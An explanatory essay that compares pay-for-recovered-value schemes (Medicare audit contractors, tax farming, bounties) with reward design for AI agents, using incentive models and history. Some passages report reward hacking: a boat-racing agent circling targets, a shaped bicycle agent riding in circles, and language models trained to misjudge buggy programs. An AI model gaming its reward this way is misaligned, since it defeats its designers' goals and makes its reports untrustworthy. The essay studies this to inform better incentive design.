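# Paying an optimizer only for the value it recovers: evidence from Medicare audits, tax farming, bounties and AI agents

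## What it means to be paid only for recovered value

Insurers, tax offices and other bodies that handle many payments often hire outside auditors to find errors and recover the money. Many of these auditors work for a contingency fee, a percentage of whatever they recover. Suppose an auditor whose rate is 12.5% reviews a hospital's old bills and decides that the insurer should not have paid $10,000 for a certain stay. The insurer takes the $10,000 back from the hospital, and the auditor earns $1,250. If the hospital appeals and wins, the auditor returns the $1,250 and loses only the hours it put into the file. It pays nothing toward what the hospital spent on finding the records and arguing the case.

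Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, hires auditors on roughly these terms. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program* (2009) that the first four permanent contractors' rates ranged from 9.0% to 12.5%, and that they had to return the fee to Medicare whenever an appeal overturned a finding.

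An auditor paid a percentage of the money it recovers has a strong reason to look for errors but a weaker reason to be right about them. Researchers in economics and public administration have long studied how people and firms behave under such terms. The question now applies to AI as well, because a developer can train an AI system to find overpayments and score it on the dollars it recovers.

An optimizer is any person, firm or AI system that adjusts its behavior to raise the measure that determines its pay or training. A recovery claim is a single assertion by the optimizer that somebody owes back a particular sum. A fee refund is the fee the optimizer must return when a claim is reversed. A reversal penalty is a charge on top of the refund, so a wrong claim can leave the optimizer worse off than no claim. Overreach means making recovery claims that are wrong or that cost other people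 more than they are worth.

### Auditors, tax farmers and bounty hunters

Medicare's recovery auditors are private firms that check bills after Medicare has paid them, sometimes with software alone and sometimes by having qualified staff read the medical record. The Congressional Research Service reports that they returned $693.6 million to Medicare's trust funds in a three-year trial that ended in March 2008. Two firms, Performant Recovery and Cotiviti, held all five regional contracts in mid-2025, according to *Medicare Fee for Service Recovery Audit Program*, a page kept by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare.

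A tax farmer bought from a ruler the right to collect a tax, typically for a fixed sum, and kept whatever he collected above it. Economists call this kind of bargain "selling the project to the agent". In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain that it is appealing because an agent who has paid a lump sum and keeps all the returns has every reason to choose the most productive action. That reasoning covers the buyer and the seller but leaves out the taxpayer.

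Bounty hunters are paid a set sum for each result they deliver, such as a captured fugitive or the tail of a dead rat. A rat catcher's total pay depends on the number of tails delivered, regardless of how many rats are still alive. Critics of Medicare's auditors called them bounty hunters, and the trade newsletter Part B Insider repeated the term in *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says*.

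### What the measure leaves out

All three kinds of collector work under something close to a one-sided recovered-value metric. This metric rises when the optimizer recovers value, but leaves out four things that the person who set it presumably cares about.

An optimizer paid only for recovered value can still be paid for value it wrongly took. A fee refund corrects this only when whoever lost the money appeals and wins. If a hospital decides that a $400 claim is not worth appealing, the auditor keeps its $50 fee even if the claim was valid.

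Another is the burden on the people the optimizer pursues, which they bear whether their claims are correct or wrong. Doctors and hospitals in the Medicare trial complained of repeated requests for records over several weeks, and said that small practices had to close their offices to answer one. They had an interest in the matter, and the Congressional Research Service put no dollar figure on their complaints, but answering an audit does take time.

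The metric also omits underpayments. The insurer paid too little on some of the bills, and an auditor who earns money only on overpayments has no financial reason to report them. Medicare's contract partly corrects this by paying a fee on underpayments too.

The last category is money that would have come back anyway. For example, the insurer's own software might have caught a duplicate bill a month later. The baseline is what the payer would have paid or recovered without the optimizer, and a metric that ignores it gives the optimizer credit for results it didn't cause. Even a detailed contract can do this on a small scale. Under CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025), when the payment system corrects one line of a bill and automatically changes other lines with it, the auditor generally gets credit for the whole adjustment, including lines the auditor never identified.

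Real contracts are therefore one-sided to different degrees. A fee refund makes a contract less so, and a reversal penalty less so again.

### Precision, reversal rate and baseline in numbers

Suppose an auditor makes 100 recovery claims against hospitals, each for $1,000, and 70 of them are correct. The auditor's precision, the share of all its claims that are correct, is 70%, whether or not any hospital appealed.

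The hospitals appeal 20 of the 100 claims and win 8. The reversal rate, the share of recovery claims that appeals overturn, is therefore 8% of all claims or 40% of appealed claims. A defender of the auditor will quote the 8% and a hospital association will quote the 40%, and both figures are correct. Neither rate measures the share of claims that were wrong, which is 30%. Twenty-two wrong claims stand because the hospitals either didn't appeal them or lost the appeal.

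We can also add figures for the other omissions. The insurer's own checks would have caught 25 of the 70 correct claims. Answering the auditor costs the hospitals $100 per claim. The same files contain $9,000 of underpayments, which the auditor passed over.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money recovered, after reversals | $92,000 |
| Wrongly taken and never returned | −$22,000 |
| Would have come back anyway (baseline) | −$25,000 |
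| Hospitals' cost of answering | −$10,000 |
| Underpayments left uncorrected | −$9,000 |
| Remainder | $26,000 |

The one-sided metric stands at $92,000, and at 12.5% the auditor earns $11,500. Of that, $2,750 comes from wrong claims that nobody overturned.

These subtractions are debatable. The $22,000 is a loss to the hospitals but a gain to the insurer, so an insurer that looks only at its own books would not subtract it. The $9,000 was missing before the auditor arrived, and it may be fairer to call it work not done than harm. Anyone who writes a fuller measure has to choose how to weight such amounts, while the one-sided metric implicitly sets all the weights to zero.

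In Medicare's early figures, the reversal rate also depends heavily on the denominator. By the end of August 2008, health care providers had appealed 118,051 of the trial's 525,133 overpayment findings and won 40,155 times, which is 34.0% of the findings they appealed and 7.6% of all findings. Measuring precision requires re-examining claims whether or not they were appealed. The Congressional Research Service reported that when CMS paid for an independent review of an auditor's denials of payment to rehabilitation facilities in California, the reviewer disagreed with 40% of the sample. These denials came from a category that had already drawn complaints in Congress, so the 40% cannot be generalized to the whole program, but it shows that the error rate in one category can be far above the program-wide reversal rate.

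### Why a reward resembles a fee schedule

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, formally states the goal as finding a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the reward function as providing "the numerical signal that guides the agent's behavior." The designer writes that function or builds a system that produces it. For an agent that looks for overpayments, the easiest reward function to write is dollars recovered.

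An agent can earn a high reward without doing what its designer wanted, which is usually called reward hacking. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball over and over without trying to win. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount a real case from OpenAI, in which developers rewarded an agent for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The agent learned to circle a group of point-scoring targets and never finished the race.

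People do similar things under contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists' example of a garage whose mechanics mislead customers about what needs repairing because they are paid for completed repairs. The garage can easily count repairs but has difficulty telling whether a diagnosis was honest.

In theory, a principal, the party who wants the work done, could write a complete contract that fixes the agent's pay for every action in every circumstance, but in practice nobody can. People fail to foresee some circumstances, drafting terms for others costs more than it seems worth, and no court could verify some of the facts at a reasonable price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart for each of these obstacles in reward design. The designer also fails to foresee cases, runs short of engineering time, and has some goals that no known training method can implement. They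 conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that matter to the principal and an agent whose reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. On the account given above, L is at least five for recovery work, counting the money recovered and the four omissions, while J is one under a one-sided recovered-value metric.

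### Where a trained agent differs from a contractor

People who work under incomplete contracts already know a good deal about how to behave. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because its reward function has no term for vases. A human mover with an equally bare contract walks around the vase, because she expects that otherwise she would have to pay for it, lose the job, or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gaps in her contract. A human auditor likewise has reasons to drop an absurd claim even when it would pay, but an AI agent will have such reasons only if it acquired them in training.

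Money also affects contractors and AI agents differently. A contractor can look at a fee schedule with a heavy reversal penalty and refuse the job. If it accepts and does badly, it can go bankrupt, and the people it has wronged may be able to sue it. A trained agent earns no wage and cannot opt out. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that AI agents have no legal identity for holding money, and suggests that a company could let them use some of its resources in place of a paycheck. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article, doubts that fines or threats to reputation would deter software that does not by default value money or reputation. It argues that teaching an agent to value its own funds could make matters worse, because the agent would then have interests that could conflict with those of the person it works for.

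Instead of a fine, the designer can use a negative reward, which makes the behavior that produced it less likely during training. An insurer cannot collect a penalty larger than a contractor's assets, and a harsh enough schedule of penalties will attract no bidders, but a designer can make the negative reward any size. The agent cannot turn the work down, although it may learn to make no claims at all, which is equivalent. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note that an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear than a worker's and depends on its training, but also that developers can program or train its "utility" directly, which allows better control.

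*Governing AI Agents* urges caution about the whole comparison because incentives address motivation, while the harm AI agents do often comes from a lack of competence. An agent that misreads an unusual bill may have no motive for doing so. A penalty would help in that case only if it taught the agent to hold back when unsure.

A firm on a contingency fee may also use an AI agent to find its claims. The firm can still refuse work or be sued, while the agent acts on whatever reward its developers chose, and their incentives may differ.

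### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economists can calculate exactly what a purely self-interested optimizer would do under a given fee and penalty, including how sure it would need to be before a claim was worth making. But the result holds only for optimizers that resemble the one in the model. Historical records of tax farms and bounty schemes cover real people with large sums at stake over decades or centuries. They show which abuses occurred and how rulers tried to stop them, though war, corruption and weak courts often make it hard to tell whether the way people were paid caused an abuse.

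Medicare's audit records provide counts in the hundreds of thousands, but they are subject to selection because hospitals choose which findings to appeal. Randomized trials and natural experiments, in which a rule changes for some people and not for others, come closer to isolating the effect of an audit or a payment rule, but they usually measure a few outcomes in one setting. AI systems already used to recover or save money provide evidence from outside the laboratory, but seldom with a comparison group.

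Experiments on agents in training allow the tightest control, because the researcher can change only the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models to judge whether short computer programs contained a bug. The verdict "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, even on a buggy program. The verdict "buggy" earned a different reward, and only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. When the reward for "correct" was too high, models learned to call buggy programs correct. When the reward for answering "buggy" on a buggy program averaged about three times the reward for "correct", two models learned to call about half of the correct programs buggy. When it averaged twice as much, they judged correct programs about as well as before training.

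That last result is relevant to recovery work because the payment rules are similar. The models earned nothing for a false bug report, much as an auditor who must refund the fee earns nothing on a reversed claim, yet a large enough prize for true reports still led them to file a great many false ones. One difference is that every report the models filed was checked, while a Medicare auditor keeps the full fee, without a check, on any claim the hospital doesn't appeal.

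## What theory predicts

An auditor on a contingency fee decides for each file whether to make a claim. Suppose that it cares only about its own average income. Let V be the sum claimed, f the fee rate, c the auditor's cost of making the claim, p the chance that the claim is right, and a the chance that an appeal reverses a wrong claim. For simplicity, assume that right claims always stand. The running example is a $10,000 claim that costs $100 to make and carries a 12.5% fee, where appeals reverse half of all wrong claims.

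### When a claim pays

If the auditor keeps its fee whatever happens on appeal, it earns fV − c, or $1,150, on a claim. This profit does not depend on the chance that the claim is right, so the auditor files any claim whose fee exceeds the $100 cost.

Under a fee refund, the auditor loses the fee when the claim is wrong and an appeal reverses it, which happens with probability a(1 − p). Its average income from the claim is

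fV[1 − a(1 − p)] − c.

For a claim the auditor knows to be wrong, p is zero and the formula gives a profit of $525. The refund roughly halves the profit on a bad claim but leaves it well worth filing. Filing becomes unprofitable only when a rises above 1 − c/(fV), which is 92% here. Since a is the chance that the hospital appeals multiplied by the chance that it then wins, a could not reach 92% if one hospital in ten did not appeal, even if the appeals court made no mistakes.

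A reversal penalty of K on top of the refund changes the average income to

fV − c − a(1 − p)(fV + K).

The penalty at which a claim breaks even is $1,050 if the claim is known to be wrong and $3,350 if it has a 50% chance of being right.

| Rule | Certainly right | 50% likely to be right | Certainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee kept regardless | $1,150 | $1,150 | $1,150 |
| Fee refund | $1,150 | $837.50 | $525 |
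| Fee refund plus K = $3,350 | $1,150 | $0 | −$1,150 |

The rules also differ in how much they reward care. Suppose a nurse's review of the record would let the auditor raise p from 60% to 90%. This is worth nothing to an auditor who keeps the fee regardless, $187.50 to one subject to the refund, and $690 to one who also faces the penalty. If the review costs $200, only the auditor who faces the penalty will order it.

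### How large the penalty should be

Whether the auditor ought to file a 50% claim depends on how much damage a wrong one does. Let H be the average harm from a wrong claim, including money the hospital never gets back and the cost of fighting. The auditor keeps a share f of what it recovers, so a natural target is for it to bear the same share of the harm. A wrong claim brings it (1 − a)fV on average in fees that nobody takes back, and costs it aK in penalties. Setting the difference equal to −fH gives

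K = f[H + (1 − a)V]/a.

When H is zero, the penalty is still $1,250, because it must cancel the fees from wrong claims that stand. If a wrong claim for $10,000 does $10,000 of harm, the penalty is $3,750 and the auditor files only when p exceeds 54%. The threshold is a little over one half because the auditor pays the whole $100 cost of a claim but keeps only an eighth of the proceeds.

The required penalty grows quickly as appeals become rarer. If appeals reverse one wrong claim in ten, the same harm requires a penalty of $23,750, more than twice the sum in dispute. In the earlier example of 100 claims for $1,000 each, appeals reversed 8 of the 30 wrong ones. With a harm of $1,000 per wrong claim, the penalty would be $812.50, compared with a fee of $125.

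With a penalty that large, the assumption that right claims always survive appeal matters. Suppose appeals mistakenly overturn 10% of right claims. Under the $23,750 penalty, a right claim then loses the auditor $1,350 on average, so the auditor stops filing right claims too. If appeals overturn right and wrong claims equally often, no penalty can discourage the wrong ones without discouraging the right ones just as much. Catching more of the wrong claims is therefore better than raising the penalty on the few that are caught. Raising a from 10% to 50% lowers the penalty from $23,750 to $3,750.

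### Paying enforcers by results

The classic argument for paying by results is that it deters bribery. A salaried inspector gains little from reporting an offender who faces a large fine, so the offender can afford to bribe the inspector. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed letting private people and firms investigate and prosecute offenses and keep the entire fine when they won. An enforcer who would collect the whole fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes the proposal as also requiring enforcers who lost to reimburse the defendant's legal expenses.

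In the notation above, Becker and Stigler set f at 100% and K at the cost of the defense. A 12.5% fee leaves more room for bribes. An auditor would earn $1,250 for recovering $10,000, so a hospital that owes that amount could offer the auditor $2,000 to overlook the bill, and both would gain. Becker and Stigler's penalty also looks small by the standard just derived. If the defense costs $2,000 and courts catch half of the wrong claims, an enforcer earns $3,900 on average from a $10,000 claim it knows to be wrong. But their enforcer has to win in court before collecting anything, so a court reviews every claim, whereas Medicare's appeals process reviews only the claims that hospitals contest.

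Landes and Posner found that private enforcers would enforce the law too heavily even if they never accused an innocent person. Suppose an offense does $1,000 of harm. The state could catch every offender and fine each one $1,000, or catch one in ten and fine that one $10,000. Both policies equally deter an offender who weighs only the average cost, but the second needs far fewer investigators. A public agency can set the high fine and still choose to catch few people. Private enforcers earn $10,000 per conviction, so new firms keep entering until a conviction costs that much to obtain. They catch more than one in ten offenders, and the savings that justified the high fine disappear. A single private enforcer would enforce less, since it would notice that heavier enforcement leaves fewer offenders to fine, but in the model it still enforces too much.

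Landes and Posner compared private enforcement with an ideal public agency, and acknowledged that a real one might do worse than private firms. They also considered how someone paid per conviction could find more people to convict by inventing an offense, accusing the wrong person, or encouraging a crime that would not otherwise have happened. He could also let a planned crime go ahead, because the completed crime carries a heavier fine. Landes and Posner saw no good reason to think such abuses more common among private enforcers than public ones. They expected the abuses to be limited, because convicting an innocent person who fights back is expensive and an enforcer who waits may lose the case to a rival. In recovery work, the first safeguard is weaker when hospitals don't contest small claims, and the second when one firm holds the contract for a whole region.

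Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that private enforcers can also enforce too little. They have to cover their costs from fines, and successful enforcement leaves few offenders to pay fines. In one of his examples, put in dollars, everyone has $1,000, which is also the largest possible fine. People's gains from the offense are spread evenly between zero and $1,000, and catching every offender would cost $250 per person in the population.

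Competing enforcers in this example catch 75% of offenders. Offenders then pay $750 on average, so only the quarter of the population with more than that to gain still offends. Fines bring in $187.50 per head, which equals the cost of enforcement. If each offense does $1,150 of harm, the best policy is to catch 90% of offenders. Only a tenth of the population would then offend, so fines would bring in $90 per head against costs of $225, and no private firm would catch that many. A monopolist catches 37.5%, the rate that maximizes its profit.

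In the same example, smaller harms lead to too much private enforcement, as Landes and Posner predicted, so the two results are compatible. Polinsky finds more generally that there is too little private enforcement once the harm is large enough, whatever the relative costs of public and private enforcers, provided that fines can deter everyone or nearly everyone.

He also found that the state could repair the shortfall by paying competing enforcers a bounty different from the fine. In the example, a bounty of $2,500 per offender would support a 90% detection rate. But if the bounty is larger than the fine, an enforcer and a willing "offender" could fabricate an offense and share the difference. No bounty is large enough to repair the shortfall with a monopolist, because the number of people it catches peaks when it detects half of all offenders, and beyond that point better enforcement reduces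 its income. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later model of a single monitor paid per detection, strengthens the argument that such a monitor avoids strong deterrence. An auditor with a region to itself is in a similar position, because it loses future fees whenever it teaches a hospital to bill correctly.

### Effort leaves the unpaid tasks

In these models, the enforcer has a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an agent with several tasks, some easy to measure and others hard or impossible to measure. The agent divides its effort among them, and the employer pays a base wage plus a rate for each measured result. In the main version of the model, the agent's cost depends only on its total attention across all tasks, so when the employer raises the pay for one task, the agent shifts attention to it from the rest.

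Holmstrom and Milgrom open with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure the other tasks competing for the agent's time, the weaker the incentive on the measured task should be. This helps explain why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a flat salary.

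Recovery auditors are rewarded for finding overpayments, much as teachers may be rewarded for test scores. The same auditor could spend its hours looking for underpayments, reading borderline records more carefully, or telling the insurer which software fault keeps producing bad bills. A higher fee on overpayments means the auditor gives up more income by doing this other work, even though the contract forbids none of it. A reversal penalty restores some care in reading records but doesn't encourage the other two tasks.

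A flat salary, though, gives the auditor little reason to work hard at anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose that the employer give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weaker ones. An insurer could keep a contingency-fee firm for overpayments and have salaried staff look for underpayments and faults in the payment system. This would keep the fee from drawing effort away from the salaried staff's tasks, but it would not make the contingency-fee firm more accurate.

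### The case for opposed partisans

The best defense of one-sided pay is *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), which argues that two partisans, each paid to find evidence for one side, can uncover more than a single neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model and builds on it. In the model, a decision maker chooses between two opposite changes and the status quo. She can see the evidence investigators bring her but cannot write a contract that depends on it, so their pay has to depend on her decision.

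An insurer reviewing a hospital bill can cut the payment, raise it or leave it alone. If an investigator finds equally good evidence for cutting it and for raising it, the insurer leaves the payment alone, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who finds both pieces of evidence therefore looks no more productive than one who did no work.

Suppose that searching for evidence on one side costs $600 and succeeds 40% of the time, and that a lone investigator earns a prize whenever the payment changes. Searching one side gives her a 40% chance of the prize. Searching both raises it only to 48%, because 16% of the time she finds evidence on both sides and gets nothing. The prize must be at least $7,500 for the second search to cover its cost, and at that level the insurer pays her an average of $3,600 for $1,200 of work. Even this prize is enough only if she commits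 to both searches in advance. Otherwise, she will stop once she finds evidence for one side, since finding evidence for the other would lose her the prize.

The insurer could instead hire two advocates, one for each side, and pay each a prize only when the decision goes her way. Each wins 24% of the time, when she finds evidence and her opponent does not. A prize of $2,500 covers her search, so the insurer pays $1,200 on average for the same two searches. The insurer sees both sides of the case, although neither advocate is paid to be fair.

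The result depends on Beniers and colleagues' assumptions that the advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence, and that the decision maker understands what she is shown and acts on it correctly. Each side also needs an advocate with a reason to search, and the advocates must have opposing interests. Using a different model of expert advice, Krishna and Morgan found in *A Model of Expertise* (1999) that a decision maker never benefits from consulting two experts who are biased in the same direction. Hiring a second contingency-fee auditor would not supply an opposing advocate.

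Recovery contracts usually meet these conditions only in part. The insurer pays the auditor to argue that a payment was too high, while the hospital must pay for its own defense. The hospital has good reason to hire a lawyer over a $100,000 claim, and the arrangement may then work much as Dewatripont and Tirole describe. But it won't hire one over a $400 claim, so the insurer hears only the auditor's argument. An auditor can also, in effect, conceal evidence by skipping the page of a medical record that supports the hospital.

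The order of events in an appeal is less of a problem. Beniers and colleagues show that letting one advocate search first and the other respond can be cheaper than having both search at once, because the second advocate's reward can depend on what the first one found. The drawback is a slower decision or a less thorough search.

### Why loss and repair can pay forever

Appeals and opposing advocates are meant to catch wrong claims. They do little about manufactured recovery, creating or preserving a problem to be paid for fixing it, because the resulting claims are correct.

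Suppose an optimizer looks after something of value v and is paid max(0, change in v) each period, so it earns the amount of any increase and loses nothing for a decrease. If v is the balance of an account that falls from $100 to $60 in one period and returns to $100 in the next, the optimizer earns nothing for the fall and $40 for the recovery. After ten such cycles it has earned $400, and the account still holds $100.

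For any sequence of changes, the sum of the increases equals the net change plus the sum of the decreases. So for a given final balance, a metric that counts only increases credits an extra dollar for every dollar lost along the way.

An optimizer paid a share of what it recovers can profit by letting a loss grow, even if it did not cause the loss. Suppose an auditor notices in January that a software fault is making the insurer overpay a hospital by $10,000 a month. It earns $1,250 if it reports the fault at once, but $15,000 if it waits until December and recovers the whole year's overpayments. All twelve claims are correct, so neither a fee refund nor a reversal penalty applies. A bounty on rat tails has the same weakness, since it pays in full for rats bred to collect it.

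If the auditor's pay also falls when the value falls, the auditor cannot profit from the cycle. It loses $40 on the fall and earns $40 on the repair, and its total pay over any number of periods is the final value minus the starting value. But the auditor would lose money every time the insurer's clerks made a mistake, which few contractors would accept. It could also gain by letting matters get worse before the starting value was recorded.

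Reinforcement learning has a theorem about the same kind of cancellation. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point on every move and gains 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. The bicycle then gains a point on every round trip, so it does better going back and forth forever than finishing. A simulated bicycle in a real experiment similarly learned to ride in circles. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move away from the goal, a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

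Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general rule. Give every state s, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add to its reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait. Whatever the potentials are, the policies that were best before the addition are still best after it. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

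The proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) follows the same steps as the account example. In the discounted sum over T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. The agent cannot affect Φ(s_0), and γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. When γ equals 1, Klassen's version requires every policy to eventually reach a final state with a potential of zero.

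The γ in the added reward must also match the agent's own discount factor. If the reward is just the signed change in the balance, an agent that discounts can profit from a repair that doesn't last. Suppose an account stands at $60 and the agent has γ = 0.9. If the agent repairs the account to $100 and then lets it fall back to $60, plain signed changes give it 40 − 0.9 × 40 = 4, while leaving the account alone gives it nothing. With the discounted formula and each state's potential set to the balance, both choices give −11.4, so the agent gains nothing from the temporary repair.

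The theorem applies to rewards added to an objective the designer has already specified correctly. Over an endless run, potential-based rewards on their own give every policy the same total, so the agent has no reason to recover anything. An auditor paid on the final value minus the starting value does have a reason to work, because its pay depends on the final value, which is not set to zero. A designer who wants an agent to recover money has to put the recovery, and the losses that offset it, into the main reward, because shaping can only help the agent learn to earn that reward.

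## Tax farming: the historical record

Rulers relied on tax farmers for about two thousand years. The terms were much like those in the models, except that the fee rate was effectively 100%.

### How the contract worked

The ruler auctioned the right to collect a particular tax in one district for a set number of years. The bidder who offered the highest rent won. He paid the rent, sometimes in advance, sent out his own staff to collect the tax, and kept the surplus or bore the loss.

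Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France*, explain why auctioning the right to collect taxes suited a ruler who knew little about his provinces. A bidder who knows the local merchants and customs spends less on collection, so he can offer more. Suppose three bidders expect to clear 90,000, 88,000 and 80,000 coins from a district after expenses. The bidding stops just above 88,000, when the second bidder drops out. The ruler gets nearly all the value of the right without finding out what collecting the tax costs.

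To compare this with a percentage fee, suppose people in a district owe 100,000 coins in an ordinary year and collecting them costs 2,500. A tax farmer who pays a rent of 87,500 and an agent who keeps 12.5% of collections would each make a profit of 10,000 that year, but their profits would differ in years when collections were higher or lower.

| Year | Farmer's profit | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|
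| Collects the 100,000 owed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Also takes 10,000 that nobody owes | 20,000 | 11,250 |
| Bad harvest, collects 70,000 | −20,000 | 6,250 |

Collecting 10,000 too much doubles the tax farmer's profit and raises the agent's by an eighth. After a bad harvest, the tax farmer is also trying to avoid a loss, which gives him another reason to press people who cannot pay. Neither collector bears the loss when a family sells an ox to meet his demand. By the earlier formula, the penalty needed to deter a wrong claim is proportional to the fee rate, so the tax farmer's penalty would have to be eight times the agent's.

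The auction makes this worse because a bidder who plans to take 10,000 more than taxpayers owe can offer up to 10,000 more in rent than an honest rival, and so tends to win. The ruler then receives much of the extorted money as rent and has little financial reason to investigate complaints until taxpayers run out of money.

Tax farmers did not always bear the whole risk of a bad year. Johnson and Koyama report that the English and French crowns both reduced the rent after wars and other shocks. A farmer who keeps his windfalls but can negotiate a lower rent after a loss has a contract closer to the one-sided metric than it appears in the table.

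### Rome's publicani

Roman tax farmers, the publicani, came mostly from the equites, a wealthy class below the senators. They were most notorious for collecting taxes in Asia, a province in what is now western Turkey. Under its former kings, cities had collected the royal taxes themselves and could negotiate the yearly rates. According to *The Publicani and the Governors of Asia* (Wang, 2023), from 123 BC officials in Rome auctioned five-year contracts to collect the province's taxes, and the winners paid up front.

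The tax farmers expanded their business by declaring more things taxable, including fisheries, saltworks and temple land. Near Ephesus they took the income from two sacred lakes, which earlier kings had seized and Rome had given back to the goddess. The Ephesians sent an ambassador, Artemidorus, to Rome, and he won the lakes back. An appeal could therefore succeed, but it took a city with the means to send an embassy to Rome, so a farmer who overcharged a single household had little to fear from the Senate.

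The courts made things worse for the provincials. A law of 123 BC had put equites on the juries that tried officials for extortion. When the governor Scaevola and his aide Rutilius restrained the tax farmers in the 90s BC, the farmers' friends in Rome accused Rutilius of extortion, and a jury of equites convicted him. Ancient historians thought the verdict disgraceful. Rutilius spent his exile in Smyrna, a city in the province he had been convicted of extorting money from. In the earlier model's terms, the chance that a court would reverse a wrong claim was small, and an official who tried to raise that chance risked ruin.

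Governors could have protected taxpayers, but many joined in. *Tax collection in the Roman Empire* (Gutiérrez and Martínez-Esteller, 2022) points out that governors drew no salary and seldom expected a second term, and that Rome kept no provincial census against which to check a tax farmer's demand. Complaints about a governor might also go no further than his relatives. In 59 BC, Cicero told his brother Quintus, then governor of Asia, how he had soothed leading men from several Greek cities who were complaining about Quintus (*Cicero's Letters to and from his brother Quintus, Book 1*).

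The largest sums in the Roman record are poor evidence about tax farming. In 84 BC the general Sulla punished Asia for siding with an invader by demanding 20,000 talents of silver, which covered five years' taxes and the cost of the war. The cities borrowed to pay, and by about 70 BC they owed 120,000 talents. The governor Lucullus then capped interest at 1% a month, canceled interest that exceeded the original loan, and limited creditors to a quarter of a debtor's income. The province cleared its debts within four years. Wang treats the lenders as tax farmers, and many probably were. But most of the debt was interest on a levy that Sulla had imposed directly, so a percentage fee or a salaried tax office would not have prevented it.

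The farmers could also lose money, but they did not always bear the full loss. In 61 BC the company that held the tax contract for Asia told the Senate that it had bid too much and asked to cancel the contract. Cicero found the request shameful but supported it because he thought the state should not risk alienating the equites. Two years later Julius Caesar released the company from a third of what it owed and warned it to bid less recklessly.

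In 48 BC, Caesar stopped tax farmers from collecting Asia's direct taxes and had local people pay his officials instead. Plutarch says he cut the total by a third, though at least one modern historian suspects this is propaganda. Brutus and Cassius soon demanded ten years' taxes in one installment, and Mark Antony then demanded another nine years' worth. These generals, who collected for themselves, took at least as much as the tax farmers had.

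Besides changing who collected taxes, Augustus, the first emperor, had officials draw up censuses, appointed and dismissed most governors himself, and sent salaried agents to supervise the remaining tax farmers. For some new taxes, the farmers handed over a percentage of what they collected instead of paying a fixed sum in advance. That would have been hard earlier, because a farmer who owes a percentage can hide part of his takings unless an inspector has records to check them against. Gutiérrez and Martínez-Esteller conclude that abuses fell sharply while revenue rose. But the reforms came as decades of civil war ended and rival armies stopped stripping the provinces, so peace alone would have brought some of the improvement.

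### Farmers who lent to kings

Elizabeth I began leasing the right to collect England's customs to competing bidders in the late 1560s. Johnson and Koyama report that historians agree she got more revenue from the farmers than from her own officials. This lends some support to Becker and Stigler's argument about bribery, since a farmer who let a smuggler's cargo through lost the duty on it. But tax farmers in early modern England and France also became bankers to the crown, which made them harder to correct.

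In 1604 her successor, James I, merged the main customs into a single Great Farm and leased it to a syndicate that could lend him money against future rent. The rent rose from £112,400 a year to £172,500 by 1638. Charles I relied on these loans to rule without calling Parliament. When Parliament regained power in 1641, it canceled the farmers' leases, refused to honor the king's debts to them, and fined them £150,000 for their part in raising "illegal taxes".

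The fine punished the farmers for collecting a tax Parliament considered unlawful, not for overcharging a particular merchant, so it differed from a reversal penalty. When they signed their leases, few farmers could have foreseen the political upheaval that led to the fine, so it can hardly have deterred them. Charles II restored the surviving farmers in the 1660s. In 1671 his government canceled the customs contract and put salaried commissioners in charge. It did the same in 1683 with the excise, a tax on goods sold inside the country.

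France used tax farming more extensively and for longer. By 1681 a single company, the Ferme générale or General Farm, held the lease to collect the salt tax, the customs and the main sales taxes. Its armed guards could search houses for smuggled salt, and the salt tax was among the most hated in the kingdom. Taxpayers could bring cases in a special tax court, but the crown, which made the rules, shared in the company's profits. A list of investors published in 1776 included the king.

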